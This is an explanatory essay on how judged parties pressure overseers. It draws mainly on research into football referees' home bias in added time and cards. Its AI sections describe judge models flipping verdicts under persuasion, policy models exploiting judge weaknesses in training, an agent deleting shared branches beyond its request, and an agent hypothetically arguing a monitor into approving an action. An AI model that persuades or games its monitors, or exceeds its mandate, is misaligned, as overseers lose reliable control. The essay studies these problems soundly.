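# Pressure from the judged party: what referees show about bias in the oversight of AI models

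## What does a referee facing a team have in common with a judge facing an AI model?

Referees, umpires and judges rule on the conduct of people who care about the ruling and often try to influence it. The same situation now arises in artificial intelligence, where developers use human raters, and increasingly other AI models, to decide whether a model's answer is good or whether an action it proposes is safe. In each case an overseer, the person or system that gives the verdict, rules on the conduct or work of a judged party. Since the early 2000s, economists have studied how judged parties sway overseers in association football (soccer). Bias is hard to detect in a court or an office, but in sport, as Butler, Butler and Singleton (2025) point out in *Objective Calls Under the Spotlight*, the rules are clear and researchers can often measure the outcome of a decision precisely.

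### Two verdicts

A football match has two halves of 45 minutes, and the clock keeps running when play stops. To make up for the lost time, the referee extends each half by a period called added time, stoppage time or injury time. Under the rule for the 2026/27 season, which England's Football Association (The FA) sets out in *The Duration of the Match* (2026), the referee allows for substitutions, injuries, time-wasting, disciplinary sanctions, video reviews, goal celebrations and any other significant delay. At the end of the half, another official shows the minimum number of added minutes, which the referee may extend but not shorten.

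The rule has no table for converting stoppages into seconds. Many referees do not track how long play has stopped, according to *Are You Blind, Ref?*, an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. Butler and colleagues timed every match at two tournaments and found that second halves ran over by an average of 432 seconds at the 2022 World Cup and 310 seconds at the 2024 European Championship.

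A home team is a goal behind, and the announced minimum of stoppage time has run out. The crowd wants one more attack. The home captain tells the referee that a visiting player spent a minute pretending to be hurt, while the visitors' coach points at his watch. The referee has to decide whether to end the match.

Claude Code is a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, a model that works through a task by running commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a separate line of work on a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. Suppose a monitor, a person or model that watches an agent's actions and can flag or block them, has to rule on that command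 before it runs. Suppose also that the agent has attached an explanation in which it says that the branches are its own and that the user's request already covered them.

The referee and the monitor both have to rule quickly and on partial knowledge, some of which comes from a party with an interest in the result. That party may be telling the truth. The captain may be right about the feigned injury, and the agent may really have created those branches. One large difference is that the referee hears two sides pulling in opposite directions, while the monitor usually hears only one.

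### What the AI verdicts are for

A judge model is an AI model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Its most consequential use is in training another model, called the policy model. The policy model writes several answers to a question, the judge model scores them, and the training procedure makes the policy model more likely to give answers like the high-scoring ones. This process is called reinforcement learning, and the score is called the reward.

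Often the judge model works from a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y),$$

where $c_k$ is a criterion, $w_k$ its weight and $s$ the judge's score on it. For a medical question one criterion might be whether the answer tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance. In *Rubricon* (2026) the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 1,204 health prompts, with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite checking each answer against a rubric. They then tested the result on 500 further prompts, using criteria that physicians had written. The same Gemini model did the checking in the test, so a weakness in that judge which the policy model had learned to exploit could have raised the test score too.

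A referee's wrong call damages one match, but when a judge scores wrongly in training, the model learns from the error over thousands of answers. *RubricCraft* (2026) warns that once a rubric serves as a reward, "its defects become the policy's target". Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, observed this pattern with judges that score without reasoning first. As training went on, scores from the judge used in training rose while those from a stronger judge fell.

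A monitor's verdict gives or refuses an AI agent permission to act. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier, itself an AI model, allows or blocks the riskier commands in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that this mode has been the default for new sessions on several of the product's plans since 14 August 2026. After a mistaken block, the agent can usually try another route, but a mistaken approval can result in the loss of a user's database.

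### Information, pressure and error

A flip happens when an overseer rules one way, hears something and then rules the other way, although the case hasn't changed. Whether the flip is good depends on what caused it.

Information should change a verdict. If an assistant tells the referee that an injury held up play for three minutes, the referee should add more time. If the agent points to a log showing that it created the branches an hour ago, the monitor has better grounds to allow the deletion. Pressure is influence that carries no evidence about the case's merits, such as a roar from the stands or an agent's assurance that unnamed experts agree with it. Random error needs no outside cause, as when a referee misreads a watch or a judge model gives the same answer different scores on two tries.

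A judge may change its answer because of random error, a second look, or pressure, and the three are hard to tell apart from outside. To separate them, Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, gave two AI judges 100 questions, each with two candidate answers, and recorded which answer the judge preferred. They then asked again with the identical prompt, with a neutral request to reconsider, and with a challenge that expressed doubt, cited experts who disagreed, or gave reasons for a particular answer. Repeating the prompt measured random error, and the neutral request measured the effect of a second look, so any further change could be attributed to the challenge. The judges' preferences were stable under the first two conditions but often changed under the challenge.

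The reasons are harder to classify. They add no new answer for the judge to read, but they may point to a mistake the judge overlooked, in which case they are information. Where the correct verdict is known, we can also check whether a flip is corrective (towards the correct answer) or corrupting (away from it). An overseer who responds to information should produce mostly corrective flips. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), a test of nine AI models as judges, most flips under challenge were corrupting.

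Lopsided errors do not prove pressure, either. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Nobody had argued with the testers. They had got used to clicking "approve", and those who had already seen 50 or more requests caught only about 5%. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had people check an AI model's answers to questions on law, surgery and an artificial language. After researching online, participants were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Keeping the judged party away from the overseer would not have fixed the testers' inattention, and it probably would not have done much to reduce the participants' overconfidence.

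*Favoritism under multiple sources of social pressure* (Békés, Borza and Fleck, 2024) sets out the economists' distinction between two forms of pressure, conformity and persuasion. Conformity works through the overseer's wish to meet the expectations of people around them. Persuasion is an attempt by an interested party to change the verdict by communicating with the overseer. A referee who dreads being whistled at by 50,000 fans may conform before anyone has said a word, and a rule against talking to the referee would not prevent this. Unlike a crowd's roar, persuasion can convey information as well as pressure.

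On 29 November 2026, Manchester City's players surrounded the referee after he refused them a penalty in the final seconds of added time at Arsenal, as Ammon News' *Man City boss Maresca demands apology over Gyokeres handball row* reported. The club then formally asked the refereeing body to explain five decisions, according to IANS's *Man City seek clarity from Pro Ref over decisions in Arsenal draw* (2026). Both actions were forms of persuasion, whether or not City had a good case for the penalty. The formal request could not change that match, but it might influence an official in the next one.

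Conformity can be hard to distinguish from doing the job properly. For situations the rules don't cover, IFAB, the board that writes football's rules, told referees in its *Laws of the Game 2021/22* (2021) to decide in the spirit of the game and to ask "what would football want/expect?" Some attention to expectations is thus part of the referee's instructions. *Jagged Judges* suggests that AI judges tend to yield because training on human preferences may have rewarded agreement, an explanation that doesn't require them to fear a crowd.

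### A simple model of pressure

The following is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Let $e$ be the evidence for one side, positive if that side deserves the verdict and negative if it does not. Let $p$ be the pressure in that side's favour, net of any pressure from the other side, and $k$ the overseer's sensitivity to pressure. The overseer rules for the side when

$$e + kp > 0.$$

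Suppose the evidence $e$ is spread evenly from −10 to 10 across many cases. With no pressure, the side wins whenever $e$ is above 0, which is half the time. When $kp = 1$, the side wins whenever $e$ is above −1, which is 55% of the time. The pressure changes only the 5% of verdicts where $e$ is between −1 and 0, which are all close calls, and it makes all of them wrong.

The model predicts that moderate pressure can change close calls but not clear ones, so the size of the effect depends heavily on which cases a researcher collects. If the evidence ran only from −2 to 2, the same pressure would change a quarter of the verdicts. The prediction holds only if pressure is small relative to the range of the evidence. At $kp = 8$, some fairly clear cases would change too.

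*Jagged Judges* offers a partial test. Verdicts flipped most readily on the items where the nine models had disagreed before any challenge, as the theoretical model predicts. In one dataset, scripted challenges flipped fewer verdicts on an ordinary sample than on difficult items. But a second AI model that adapted its arguments over ten turns flipped about as many on both. Either that pressure was strong enough to flip verdicts even in clear cases, or the arguments changed what the judge took the evidence to be.

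*Favoritism Under Social Pressure* (Garicano, Palacios-Huerta and Prendergast, 2005) found that Spanish football referees favoured home teams when deciding how much time to add to close games, but not to other games. This is better read as evidence about $p$, which rises with the stakes, than as evidence about close calls. The right amount of added time may be just as uncertain when the score is 4–0, but hardly anyone minds what it is.

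Butler and colleagues model the stakes for a referee who chooses when to end the half. Each extra second brings the referee a benefit $b$, such as the enjoyment of officiating on a great occasion, while the expected backlash from teams, spectators and organisers grows exponentially at a scale $c$. With a discount rate $\rho$, the best moment to end the half is $t^* = \ln(b/c)/(1+\rho)$ seconds past the announced minimum. In this model, a referee who expects less backlash for letting play continue will end the half later, whatever happened on the pitch.

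In the simpler model, stopping the judged party from speaking reduces pressure by shrinking $p$, but it also blocks arguments that could move $e$. Say the monitor in the earlier scene starts at $e = -2$ because the branches look like other people's. If the agent did create them and can point to the log, that might be worth +5, and the monitor rightly allows the deletion. Had the agent been silenced, the monitor would have wrongly refused. If the agent did not create them but its confident tone is worth +3, the monitor wrongly allows the deletion, and silencing the agent would have prevented that error.

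Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. In the company's tests, adding that material made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Without it, however, when an agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

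### Telling pressure apart from play

An experimenter can put the same case to an AI judge twice, once with a challenge and once without, but nobody can replay a football match with the crowd removed. Comparing matches with large and small crowds is a poor substitute, because successful clubs tend to have larger crowds and also differ from other clubs in many other ways.

Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which a change made for unrelated reasons lets them compare behaviour with and without a suspected cause. The Covid-19 pandemic provided one in 2020 and 2021, when authorities closed stadiums and teams played closed-door matches, with no spectators. The closures had nothing to do with refereeing, but the players also had no crowd, which complicates any comparison of what referees did.

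Home advantage is different from home bias. Home advantage is the tendency to win more at home. Békés and colleagues compare matches with a one-goal margin after 90 minutes, and the home team was ahead in 57% of them. This could happen even with perfectly fair referees, since the visitors have travelled and the home players know the ground. Home bias is narrower and refers only to decisions by officials that favour the home team more than play justifies.

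Yellow cards show how hard it is to separate a referee's bias from the way the teams play. A yellow card is a formal caution for a foul or other misconduct, and a second one in the same match sends the player off. If visiting teams get more of them, referees may be treating visitors harshly, or the home team may be attacking more, so that the visitors make more desperate tackles and earn the extra cards. An empty stadium could change both the tackling and the refereeing.

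Added time gives cleaner evidence, because a record of the match shows roughly how much the referee should have added. Békés and colleagues use logs of each pass, foul and substitution, timed to the second, to estimate how long the ball was out of play. They then compare matches in which the home team is one goal behind after 90 minutes with those in which it is one goal ahead. The way the teams play can still affect added time a little, since a losing team attacks and the referee may simply be letting an attack finish, so they also allow for how far up the pitch the losing side was passing the ball.

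## Do referees stretch added time for the home team, and who is pressing them?

Garicano, Palacios-Huerta and Prendergast opened this line of research with a study of 750 matches from Spain's top division, played in the 1994/95 and 1998/99 seasons. They looked at how much time the referee added at the end of the second half. The average was 2.93 minutes. Referees added 35% more than that when the home team was one goal behind, and 29% less when it was one goal ahead. That is roughly 3.96 minutes against 2.08, a gap of 113 seconds.

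A match might run longer when the visitors lead even if the referee is unbiased. Visitors protecting a lead may feign more injuries than a home team would in front of its own fans, and the referee should then add more time. The economists therefore controlled for the cards and substitutions in each match. *Referee Bias*, a survey of research on officials by Dohmen and Sauermann (2015), reports that the gap never fell below 105 seconds with such controls. That figure is based on the 268 matches with a one-goal margin.

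Cards and substitutions are a crude measure of lost time, so the other checks matter more. At the end of the first half, when the losing side still has 45 minutes to recover, the economists found no significant difference in added time between matches with the home team ahead and matches with it behind. They also found no home bias when the margin was two goals or more. And when the home team scored during added time, referees cut the rest of it short. An equaliser changes what the crowd wants but not how much time was lost to injuries earlier in the half, so lost time doesn't explain why referees ended these matches sooner.

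Between the two seasons, Spain raised the reward for a win from two points to three, while a draw still earned one. A home team that lost a one-goal lead and drew now gave up two points instead of one. The bias was larger in the later season, and within a season it grew as the final matches approached. Both patterns fit the idea that referees respond to how much the people around them care about the result. But comparing two seasons four years apart can't isolate the effect of the points rule, because other changes in Spanish football during those years could also have affected the bias.

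To see whether the pressure came from the crowd, the economists compared matches by attendance. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between matches, raised the bias by 20%. For a given attendance, the bias was smaller in fuller stadiums. They reasoned that stadiums fill up when the visitors are popular or live nearby, so a full ground holds more visiting fans, who offset the home crowd. Dohmen's findings in Germany fit this explanation, with a clear home bias in matches between clubs more than 150 kilometres apart, but usually not between closer neighbours. Garicano and colleagues concluded that referees were conforming to what the crowd wanted.

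### The same comparison in other leagues

Other economists soon repeated the exercise. The table shows how much more time referees in each league added when the home team trailed by one goal than when it led by one. The figures for 2011/12 to 2020/21 come from Békés and colleagues, and the rest come from Dohmen and Sauermann's survey.

| League | Seasons | Gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 1994/95 and 1998/99 | 113 |
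| Germany | 1992/93 to 2003/04 | 22 |
| Germany | 2000/01 | 32 |
| England | 1999/2000 and 2002/03 | 32 |
| Italy | 2003/04 and 2004/05 | about 30 |
| United States | 2003 | 31 |
| Brazil | 2004 to 2008 | 11 |
| Colombia | 2005 to 2010 | 11 |
| England | 2011/12 to 2020/21 | 9 |
| Spain | 2011/12 to 2020/21 | 12 |
| France | 2011/12 to 2020/21 | 13 |
| Italy | 2011/12 to 2020/21 | 14 |
| Germany | 2011/12 to 2020/21 | 18 |

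Every row in the table has the same sign, but some of the results are less certain than they look. The American gap is significant only at the 10% level. In a longer German series, the gap was slightly reversed in two of the 14 seasons. For Colombia, *Referee Bias in Professional Soccer* reports that referees add about a quarter of a minute more when the home team trails and half a minute less when it leads, which would make the gap well above 11 seconds.

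Butler and Butler, in *Fergie Time and the Allocation of Additional Time*, found no home favouritism in 1,515 English Premier League matches from 2009 to 2013, but their sample may have been too small to detect it. The English gap of 9 seconds in the table has a standard error of about 3 seconds, which Békés and colleagues needed 1,370 one-goal matches to reach. With four seasons, Butler and Butler would have had perhaps 560 such matches and a standard error of about 5 seconds, so they could easily have missed a 9-second bias.

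*Home bias and referee bias in European football* (Böttger and Vischer, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that referees stretch added time for the home team. It found that interruptions largely explained first-half added time in 18,085 matches from 2014/15 to 2023/24. In the second half, close matches ran longer whether the home team was leading or trailing. The study's German summary, in the working-paper digest New Economics Papers (2026), specifies that one team has to be behind. Perhaps referees want to give whichever side is losing a last chance.

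Evidence from other competitions supports this. Butler and colleagues studied tournaments at neutral venues, where home advantage hardly matters. According to the University of Stirling's *Football referees add unexplained additional time*, referees at the 2022 World Cup added around a minute less for each extra goal in the margin after 90 minutes. Butler's team found no comparable effect at the 2024 European Championship. *Additional time error in association football is associated with interruption type* (2026) compared the time referees added in the Bundesliga, Germany's top division, with the time the stoppages warranted. Referees fell short by 3 minutes 16 seconds on average when the margin was more than one goal, and by 1 minute 18 seconds in other matches.

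Referees may both sympathize with the losing side and favor the home team, so that all one-goal matches run long and those with the home team behind run a few seconds longer. The Bundesliga study found some of each, since the shortfall was greatest, at 3 minutes 36 seconds, when the home team was comfortably ahead. Comparing one-goal home leads with draws helps separate the two motives. Dohmen and Sauermann note that referees in Germany and Italy gave more time to matches the home team led by one goal than to draws, whereas referees in the Spanish data gave less. The Spanish referees therefore seem to have cut matches short to protect a home lead, which the German and Italian referees did much less or not at all.

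### From 113 seconds to 13

Across all five leagues, Békés and colleagues put the gap at 13 seconds, or about 5% of added time. This is comparable to the German figure from 20 years earlier, but the Spanish figure from that time is more than eight times as large. In their footnotes they describe the Spanish figure as substantially larger, but in their conclusion they call their result comparable to the earlier findings.

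The statistical method doesn't explain the difference. The Spanish study's core model gives a bias of 9 seconds when fitted to the modern matches. Chance also looks like a poor explanation. Added time in the modern data has a standard deviation of 69 seconds between matches. If the spread was similar in 1990s Spain, a comparison within 268 matches would have a standard error of 8 or 9 seconds, and luck could not turn a bias of 13 seconds into one of 113. Even with twice the spread, it would be very unlikely.

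Dohmen and Sauermann suggest that travel distance played a part. Visiting teams in Spain travelled more than 700 kilometres on average, against less than 400 in Germany, so fewer of their fans would have been there to counter the home crowd. But Spanish cities are still just as far apart, and the gap in Spain is now 12 seconds.

They also suggest that the board showing the minimum added time may make it harder for a referee to favour anyone, because the figure is public. The fourth official first held up this figure from the touchline at the 1998 World Cup. The English and Spanish leagues adopted the board from the 1998/99 season and the German league in January 2003, and the rules have required it since the 2007/08 edition.

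These dates count against the board as an explanation. Spain had it in the later of the two seasons that Garicano and colleagues studied, when the bias was larger. Germany didn't have it for most of the period in which Dohmen measured a gap of only 22 seconds. England had it in both seasons used for the 32-second estimate. After Dohmen's period, the German gap fell only slightly. *The effects of injury time bias in soccer* reports an average of 18 seconds between 2000/01 and 2010/11, and the gap was still about 18 seconds in the following decade. The studies use different methods, so these comparisons could miss a modest effect, but they show no sign of a large one. The board also only partly constrains referees, who still choose the minimum added time and can exceed it.

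The remaining explanation, which Békés and colleagues offer tentatively, is that Spanish referees in the 1990s worked under less oversight, but nobody has tested it. Here, the 113 seconds are best treated as a finding about one league in two seasons, and 10 to 30 seconds as the usual size of the bias.

### Matches without a crowd

The newer study measures lost time better than the Spanish one and includes matches played during the pandemic. Békés and colleagues started from 18,118 matches in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain over ten seasons. In 6,667 of them, one team led by a single goal after 90 minutes.

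Their match logs record an event every 3.6 seconds on average. The interval between two events counts as wasted time if it begins with a foul, a card, a goal or the goalkeeper picking up the ball, or if it ends with a corner, a throw-in or a substitution. Any other interval longer than 30 seconds also counts, which includes injuries and drinks breaks. They dropped the 5% of matches with the longest single interruptions so that one serious injury could not distort the results.

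By this measure, the average second half contained 21 minutes of wasted time, while referees added about four minutes. Most of the difference is legitimate, because the rules treat throw-ins and corners as a natural part of play and compensate only for excessive delay. The measure therefore doesn't show how much time a referee should have added, but it lets the researchers compare matches with similar amounts of interruption. Each extra second of wasted time went with 0.18 seconds more added time. The home-team gap was 12.4 seconds before any adjustment and 13.4 seconds after, so differences in stoppages explain none of it.

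Butler and colleagues object that studies of this kind take the time of the final whistle from websites instead of measuring it. Békés and colleagues had checked their logged times against recordings of 30 matches. The logs were about two seconds late, by the same amount whichever team was ahead, so the delay doesn't affect the difference in added time between matches where the home team leads and matches where it trails.

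The stadium closures of 2020 and 2021 then allowed a direct test of the crowd. The data include 2,102 matches with no spectators at all. The researchers estimated an equation of this form:

$$T = \beta_1 L + \beta_2 C + \beta_3 (L \times C) + \gamma X + u.$$

$T$ is added time in seconds. $L$ is 1 if the home team trails by a goal and 0 if it leads by one, and $C$ is 1 for a closed-door match and 0 otherwise. $X$ is wasted time, cards, substitutions and other features of the match, including which club is at home, and $u$ is the variation these variables don't explain. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the home-team gap with a crowd present, and $\beta_3$ is the change in that gap without a crowd. If spectators caused the whole bias, $\beta_3$ would equal $-\beta_1$.

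With a crowd present, referees gave a losing home team 13.7 seconds more added time than a winning one. In empty stadiums the gap shrank by only 1.0 second, to 12.7. Békés and colleagues conclude that they can rule out the crowd as the driver of the gap.

That is a little too strong, because the standard error on the change is 5.1 seconds, which gives a 95% interval from a fall of about 11 seconds to a rise of about 9. It is unlikely that the bias vanished along with the fans, but it could have fallen by half. The estimates for individual leagues range from a fall of 6 seconds to a rise of 7 and have even wider margins of error.

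Another study of the same closures reached the opposite conclusion. *Referee Bias in Football* is also a chapter of Kocsoy's doctoral thesis at Durham University. It calculates how much time the referee should have added from the time the ball was in play, and treats any systematic departure from that as bias. It found that referees favoured home teams only when fans were present. The favouritism resumed when fans returned, so the period of impartial refereeing had no lasting effect on the officials.

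The findings conflict partly because the estimates are imprecise. Békés and colleagues' margin of error is wide enough to include a crowd effect of several seconds, but it excludes a bias that depends entirely on the crowd. Their sample of one-goal matches gives the more specific test, because it compares matches where the home side is a goal ahead and wants less added time with matches where it is a goal behind and wants more. The question is still open, especially since several studies found that home bias in cards and fouls did change in empty stadiums.

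Békés and colleagues partly reproduced the crowd effect that earlier researchers saw in ordinary matches. In their own data, bigger crowds again went with a bigger gap. But successful clubs have bigger stadiums, and the home club, the league, the season and the visitors' standing together explain about 75% of the variation in how full a ground is. Comparing large and small crowds therefore largely means comparing large and small clubs. Békés and colleagues raise the same objection to studies that found less bias where a running track separates the stands from the pitch, since none of Germany's top clubs plays in such a stadium.

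### Why suspicion falls on the host club

If the size of the club matters rather than the size of the crowd, the bias should vary with the club's standing. The gap was about 23 seconds for home teams that finished the season in the top six of their league and 11 seconds for the rest.

The gap also depended on the opponent's standing. It was about 14 seconds between clubs of equal rank, and it grew by 0.8 seconds for each place the home team stood above its opponent in the table and shrank by as much for each place below. That works out to nearly 30 seconds when the best team in a league hosted the worst, and about −1 second, or no home bias, when the worst hosted the best. Békés and colleagues got similar results when they replaced league position with the club's revenue, the market value of its players, or its Elo rating, a score calculated from past matches.

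The researchers argue that the pressure comes from the home club. Its staff look after the referee for much of match day, and gifts are fairly common. Its players and manager argue with the referee at close quarters, and the famous ones presumably have more influence. The researchers also think the bias may be unconscious. A referee is often unsure how much time to allow, and a mistake that hurts a top club may get much more news coverage than one that hurts a small club.

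Other studies give the big-club pattern some support. *The influence of referee bias on extra time in elite soccer matches* covers all 380 matches of Spain's 2014/15 season. In close games, referees tended to add more time when the stronger team was behind and less when it was ahead. Kocsoy (2026), in *The Favourite's Advantage*, examined more than 7,000 discretionary decisions in five European leagues and found a bias towards stronger teams. The bias grew with the difference in quality and was strongest in highly consequential decisions. However, Butler and Butler found only limited signs of "Fergie Time", the supposed indulgence of big clubs, named after the former Manchester United manager Alex Ferguson, and they found none in close matches.

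Still, the correlation with rank does not show that clubs persuaded referees. Nobody recorded what players, managers or club staff said to the referees in these matches, or checked whether the referees who heard the most from them added the most time. League position is a proxy for influence, and it also correlates with money, talent, popularity and press attention. Using revenue or squad value instead does little to separate these, because both largely measure the same thing as league position.

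The figures also don't fit well with one part of the explanation, the hospitality that only the host can offer the referee. If hospitality were what mattered, the bottom club should gain something from it whoever was visiting. It gains about 7 seconds across all opponents, but the gain disappears against the top club. A strong visitor seems to cancel the host's advantage, and it can't do that through hospitality. Star players, a forceful manager or the prospect of bad headlines could all put pressure on the referee in the visitors' favour.

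Fear of headlines is also a form of conformity. Broadcasters still televised every match during the closures, so a top club's supporters and the journalists who write for them could watch at home. A referee who fears their reaction may add the same 20 seconds with or without a crowd. The closed-door matches therefore test the effect of spectators in the stadium. They don't rule out the influence of public opinion or show that direct approaches from the club affect referees.

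### Do biased referees get better jobs?

Referees may also favour big clubs because they expect something in return. Békés and colleagues consider bribery extremely unlikely but take career rewards more seriously. The most prestigious matches for a European referee are in the Champions League and the Europa League, where leading clubs from different countries compete. UEFA, the governing body of European football, runs both competitions and chooses their referees. Clubs have no formal say in the choice, but the researchers suspect that the largest clubs can informally block referees they dislike. If so, referees who favour big clubs in domestic matches should get more European matches.

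For each referee and season, the researchers measured bias as how much more time he added when home teams trailed by one goal than when they led by one. This bias did not predict European appointments in the following season, after allowing for the referee's age, experience and number of domestic matches. One more second of bias went with a change of 0.01 percentage points in the chance of an appointment, which is indistinguishable from zero. The result was the same when they used only the bias towards top-six clubs.

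This is weaker evidence against career motives than it may appear, because it is hard to measure one referee's bias from a single season. The referees in the data handled about seven one-goal matches a season on average, perhaps three with the home team behind and four with it ahead. Added time varies so much from match to match that the difference between averages from such small samples would have a random error of roughly 50 seconds, compared with an average bias of 13 seconds. Even a real link between bias and appointments would probably go undetected.

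The test also covers only one kind of reward. A referee might care more about which domestic matches he gets next month, or about keeping his place in the league. The result does make it unlikely that UEFA simply picks the most blatantly helpful referees, since a bias of several minutes would have stood out from the noise.

### What the extra seconds are worth

Békés and colleagues estimate that the bias earns an influential club almost 0.4 league points a season. A team that is losing after 90 minutes goes on to draw or win in 7% of matches. Thirty more seconds lengthen added time by about 10%, so they put the chance that the bias changes a result at 0.7%. A changed result is worth 1.3 points on average, and a club in most of these leagues plays 38 matches:

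$$0.007 \times 1.3 \times 38 \approx 0.35.$$

Manchester United spends about $6.5 million for each point it wins, and on that basis they value the favour at more than $2.5 million a year. (The unrounded 0.35 points would give about $2.2 million.)

The trouble lies in the 38. The researchers measured the bias in matches where the home team was one goal ahead or behind after 90 minutes. A club plays only 19 matches at home, and about 37% of matches in the data had a one-goal margin at that stage, which leaves around seven:

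$$0.007 \times 1.3 \times 7 \approx 0.06.$$

That is roughly one point every 16 seasons, worth about $400,000 a year to Manchester United. Even this is probably too high, because it is based on a 30-second gap, which is the estimate for the best club hosting the worst. The average for top-six clubs is 23 seconds. The gap is also the full difference in added time between matches in which the home team trails and those in which it leads, so no single match receives all of it. An early footnote in the paper implies a much larger effect, equating the ordinary 13-second gap with one additional point per team per season, which is inconsistent with the paper's later calculation.

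Favours of this kind are worth six hundredths of a point a season, which is too little to do much to keep the big clubs on top, although Békés and colleagues suggest that they help. The harm comes in the occasional match when a team scores in the extra seconds. Butler and colleagues note that in the 2023/24 Premier League season, teams scored 35 goals, 3% of the total, in or after the fifth minute of added time at the end of the second half.

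## What changed when matches were played in empty stadiums?

When matches were played without crowds, the gap in added time barely changed, but the gap in cards mostly disappeared. The first evidence came from Italy, 13 years before the pandemic. On 2 February 2007, a police officer died in Catania when fans of two Sicilian clubs fought each other and the police. The government then began enforcing a safety law that most clubs had ignored since 2005, and teams whose stadiums didn't meet its requirements had to play home matches without spectators. In *Behavior under Social Pressure*, Pettersson-Lidbom and Priks (2007) compared 21 of these matches with the rest of the 2006/07 season in Italy's top two divisions. They excluded Catania's home matches because the riot might have affected that club in other ways.

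With spectators, visiting teams received 0.39 more yellow cards per match than home teams. In empty stadiums, home teams received 0.24 more. That is a swing of 0.63 cards, when the average team received about 2.6 a match. The fouls referees called also shifted, from about 19 against each side with a crowd to 20.4 against the home team and 16.6 against the visitors without one. Comparing the two teams removes the effect of anything that changes both equally, such as a general drop in intensity without a crowd.

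Some of these results are uncertain because they rest on only 21 matches. The economists also report a swing in red cards, but the closed-door matches produced just one red card, for a home player. When they controlled for the individual teams and referees, the swing in yellow cards stayed the same size but was no longer statistically significant, while the swing in fouls remained significant.

Stadium closures were rare before 2020, and leagues mostly imposed them as punishments for violence, racist abuse or corruption. Reade, Schreyer and Singleton (2022), in *Eliminating supportive crowds reduces referee bias*, found 160 matches played without fans between 2002 and spring 2020, in Italy, France and the European cups. Home teams won 36% of them, compared with 46% of about 33,000 matches with fans.

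Clubs that get their stadiums closed may differ from other clubs, so the economists compared closed-door matches with the same fixture at the same ground, played with fans within two calendar years before or after. They found at least one such match for 97 of the closed-door matches, and also allowed for the teams' strength and the referee's habits. Referees showed visitors about 20% fewer yellow cards in empty stadiums, which the economists put at over a third of a card per match. The number shown to home teams did not clearly change. The home team's advantage in goals shrank by 0.13 per match, with a standard error of 0.14, so there may have been no effect on results.

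### The pandemic matches

When football resumed in the spring of 2020, researchers could study hundreds of matches played behind closed doors. In *Experimental Effects of an Absent Crowd on Performances and Refereeing Decisions*, Bryson, Dolton and colleagues (2020) analysed 6,481 matches from the 2019/20 season in 17 countries, including 1,498 without spectators. They compared matches before and after the shutdown, adjusting for the two teams, the referee and the usual size of the crowd. Without fans, visitors received 0.22 fewer yellow cards per match and home teams about 0.10 more, though the home figure is only borderline significant. Ordinary variation in attendance had no clear effect on the gap between the teams, so the change seemed to come from the absence of a crowd rather than from a smaller one.

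*How does spectator presence affect football?* (Wunderlich, Weigelt and colleagues, 2021) compared 1,006 closed-door matches in ten European leagues with nearly 37,000 matches played in front of fans since 2010. Within the 2019/20 season, visiting teams received on average 0.33 more yellow cards per match than home teams when fans were present, and 0.15 fewer when they were absent. The gaps in fouls and red cards disappeared without fans.

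Germany restarted first, and several research teams studied it. *Home-bias in referee decisions* (Endrich and Gesche, 2020) examined 612 matches in its top two divisions, 165 of them behind closed doors. In the closed-door matches, referees treated home teams less favourably than before, mainly where the visitors normally had very little support. Dohmen's older findings on added time in matches between neighbouring clubs are consistent with this. *Judging Under Public Pressure* (Cohen, Neeman and Auferoth, 2021) followed the same two divisions for longer and found that the card gap fell from 0.33 per match to 0.05 in 395 matches with few or no fans.

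Leitner and Richlan (2021), in *No Fans–No Pressure*, compared 641 matches from the end of the 2019/20 season in eight leagues with the same rounds a year earlier. Russia let in a tenth of the usual capacity, and the other leagues let in almost nobody. Yellow cards for fouls rose by 26% for home teams and by only 3% for visitors. Leitner and Richlan conclude that referees normally favour the home team without harming the visitors.

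That contradicts Reade and colleagues, who found that almost all of the change was on the visitors' side. The table lists the studies that give figures for both teams. Cohen and colleagues count a red card as two yellows.

| Study | Closed-door matches | Home team's cards | Visitors' cards | Swing in cards per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pettersson-Lidbom and Priks | 21 | −20% | −40% | 0.63 |
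| Reade and colleagues | 97 | −5% | −20% | 0.35 |
| Bryson and colleagues | 1,498 | +5% | −8% | 0.32 |
| Leitner and Richlan | 641 | +12% | −5% | 0.35 |
| Cohen and colleagues | 395 | +25% | +8% | 0.27 |

Apart from the small Italian study, the swings are all close to a third of a card. The studies disagree on which team's treatment changed. In Italy in 2007 the total number of cards fell steeply, so the visitors seem to have gained. In Germany in 2020 it rose, so the home team seems to have lost out. But the total can also change for reasons unrelated to bias. Leitner and Richlan found that cards for unsporting behaviour fell by more than half for both teams, perhaps because players behave better without an audience.

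We can't tell from these studies whether referees had been favouring the home team or punishing the visitors, because we don't know how many cards an unbiased referee would have shown in the same matches. The swing itself is more reliable. But the four pandemic studies with their own estimates of it (the three in the table and that of Wunderlich and colleagues) shouldn't count as four separate confirmations, because all of them include Germany's top division in the early summer of 2020 and most share several other leagues.

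### Did the home team win less often?

Home advantage probably shrank, but it is unclear by how much. The share of home wins in Bryson and colleagues' data fell from 43.8% to 41.2%, but after their adjustments the fall was too small to distinguish from chance. Wunderlich and colleagues estimate that the home team's advantage in goals and points shrank by about a sixth compared with earlier in the same season, or by a third when they also used the nine previous seasons. Neither of their estimated falls was statistically significant.

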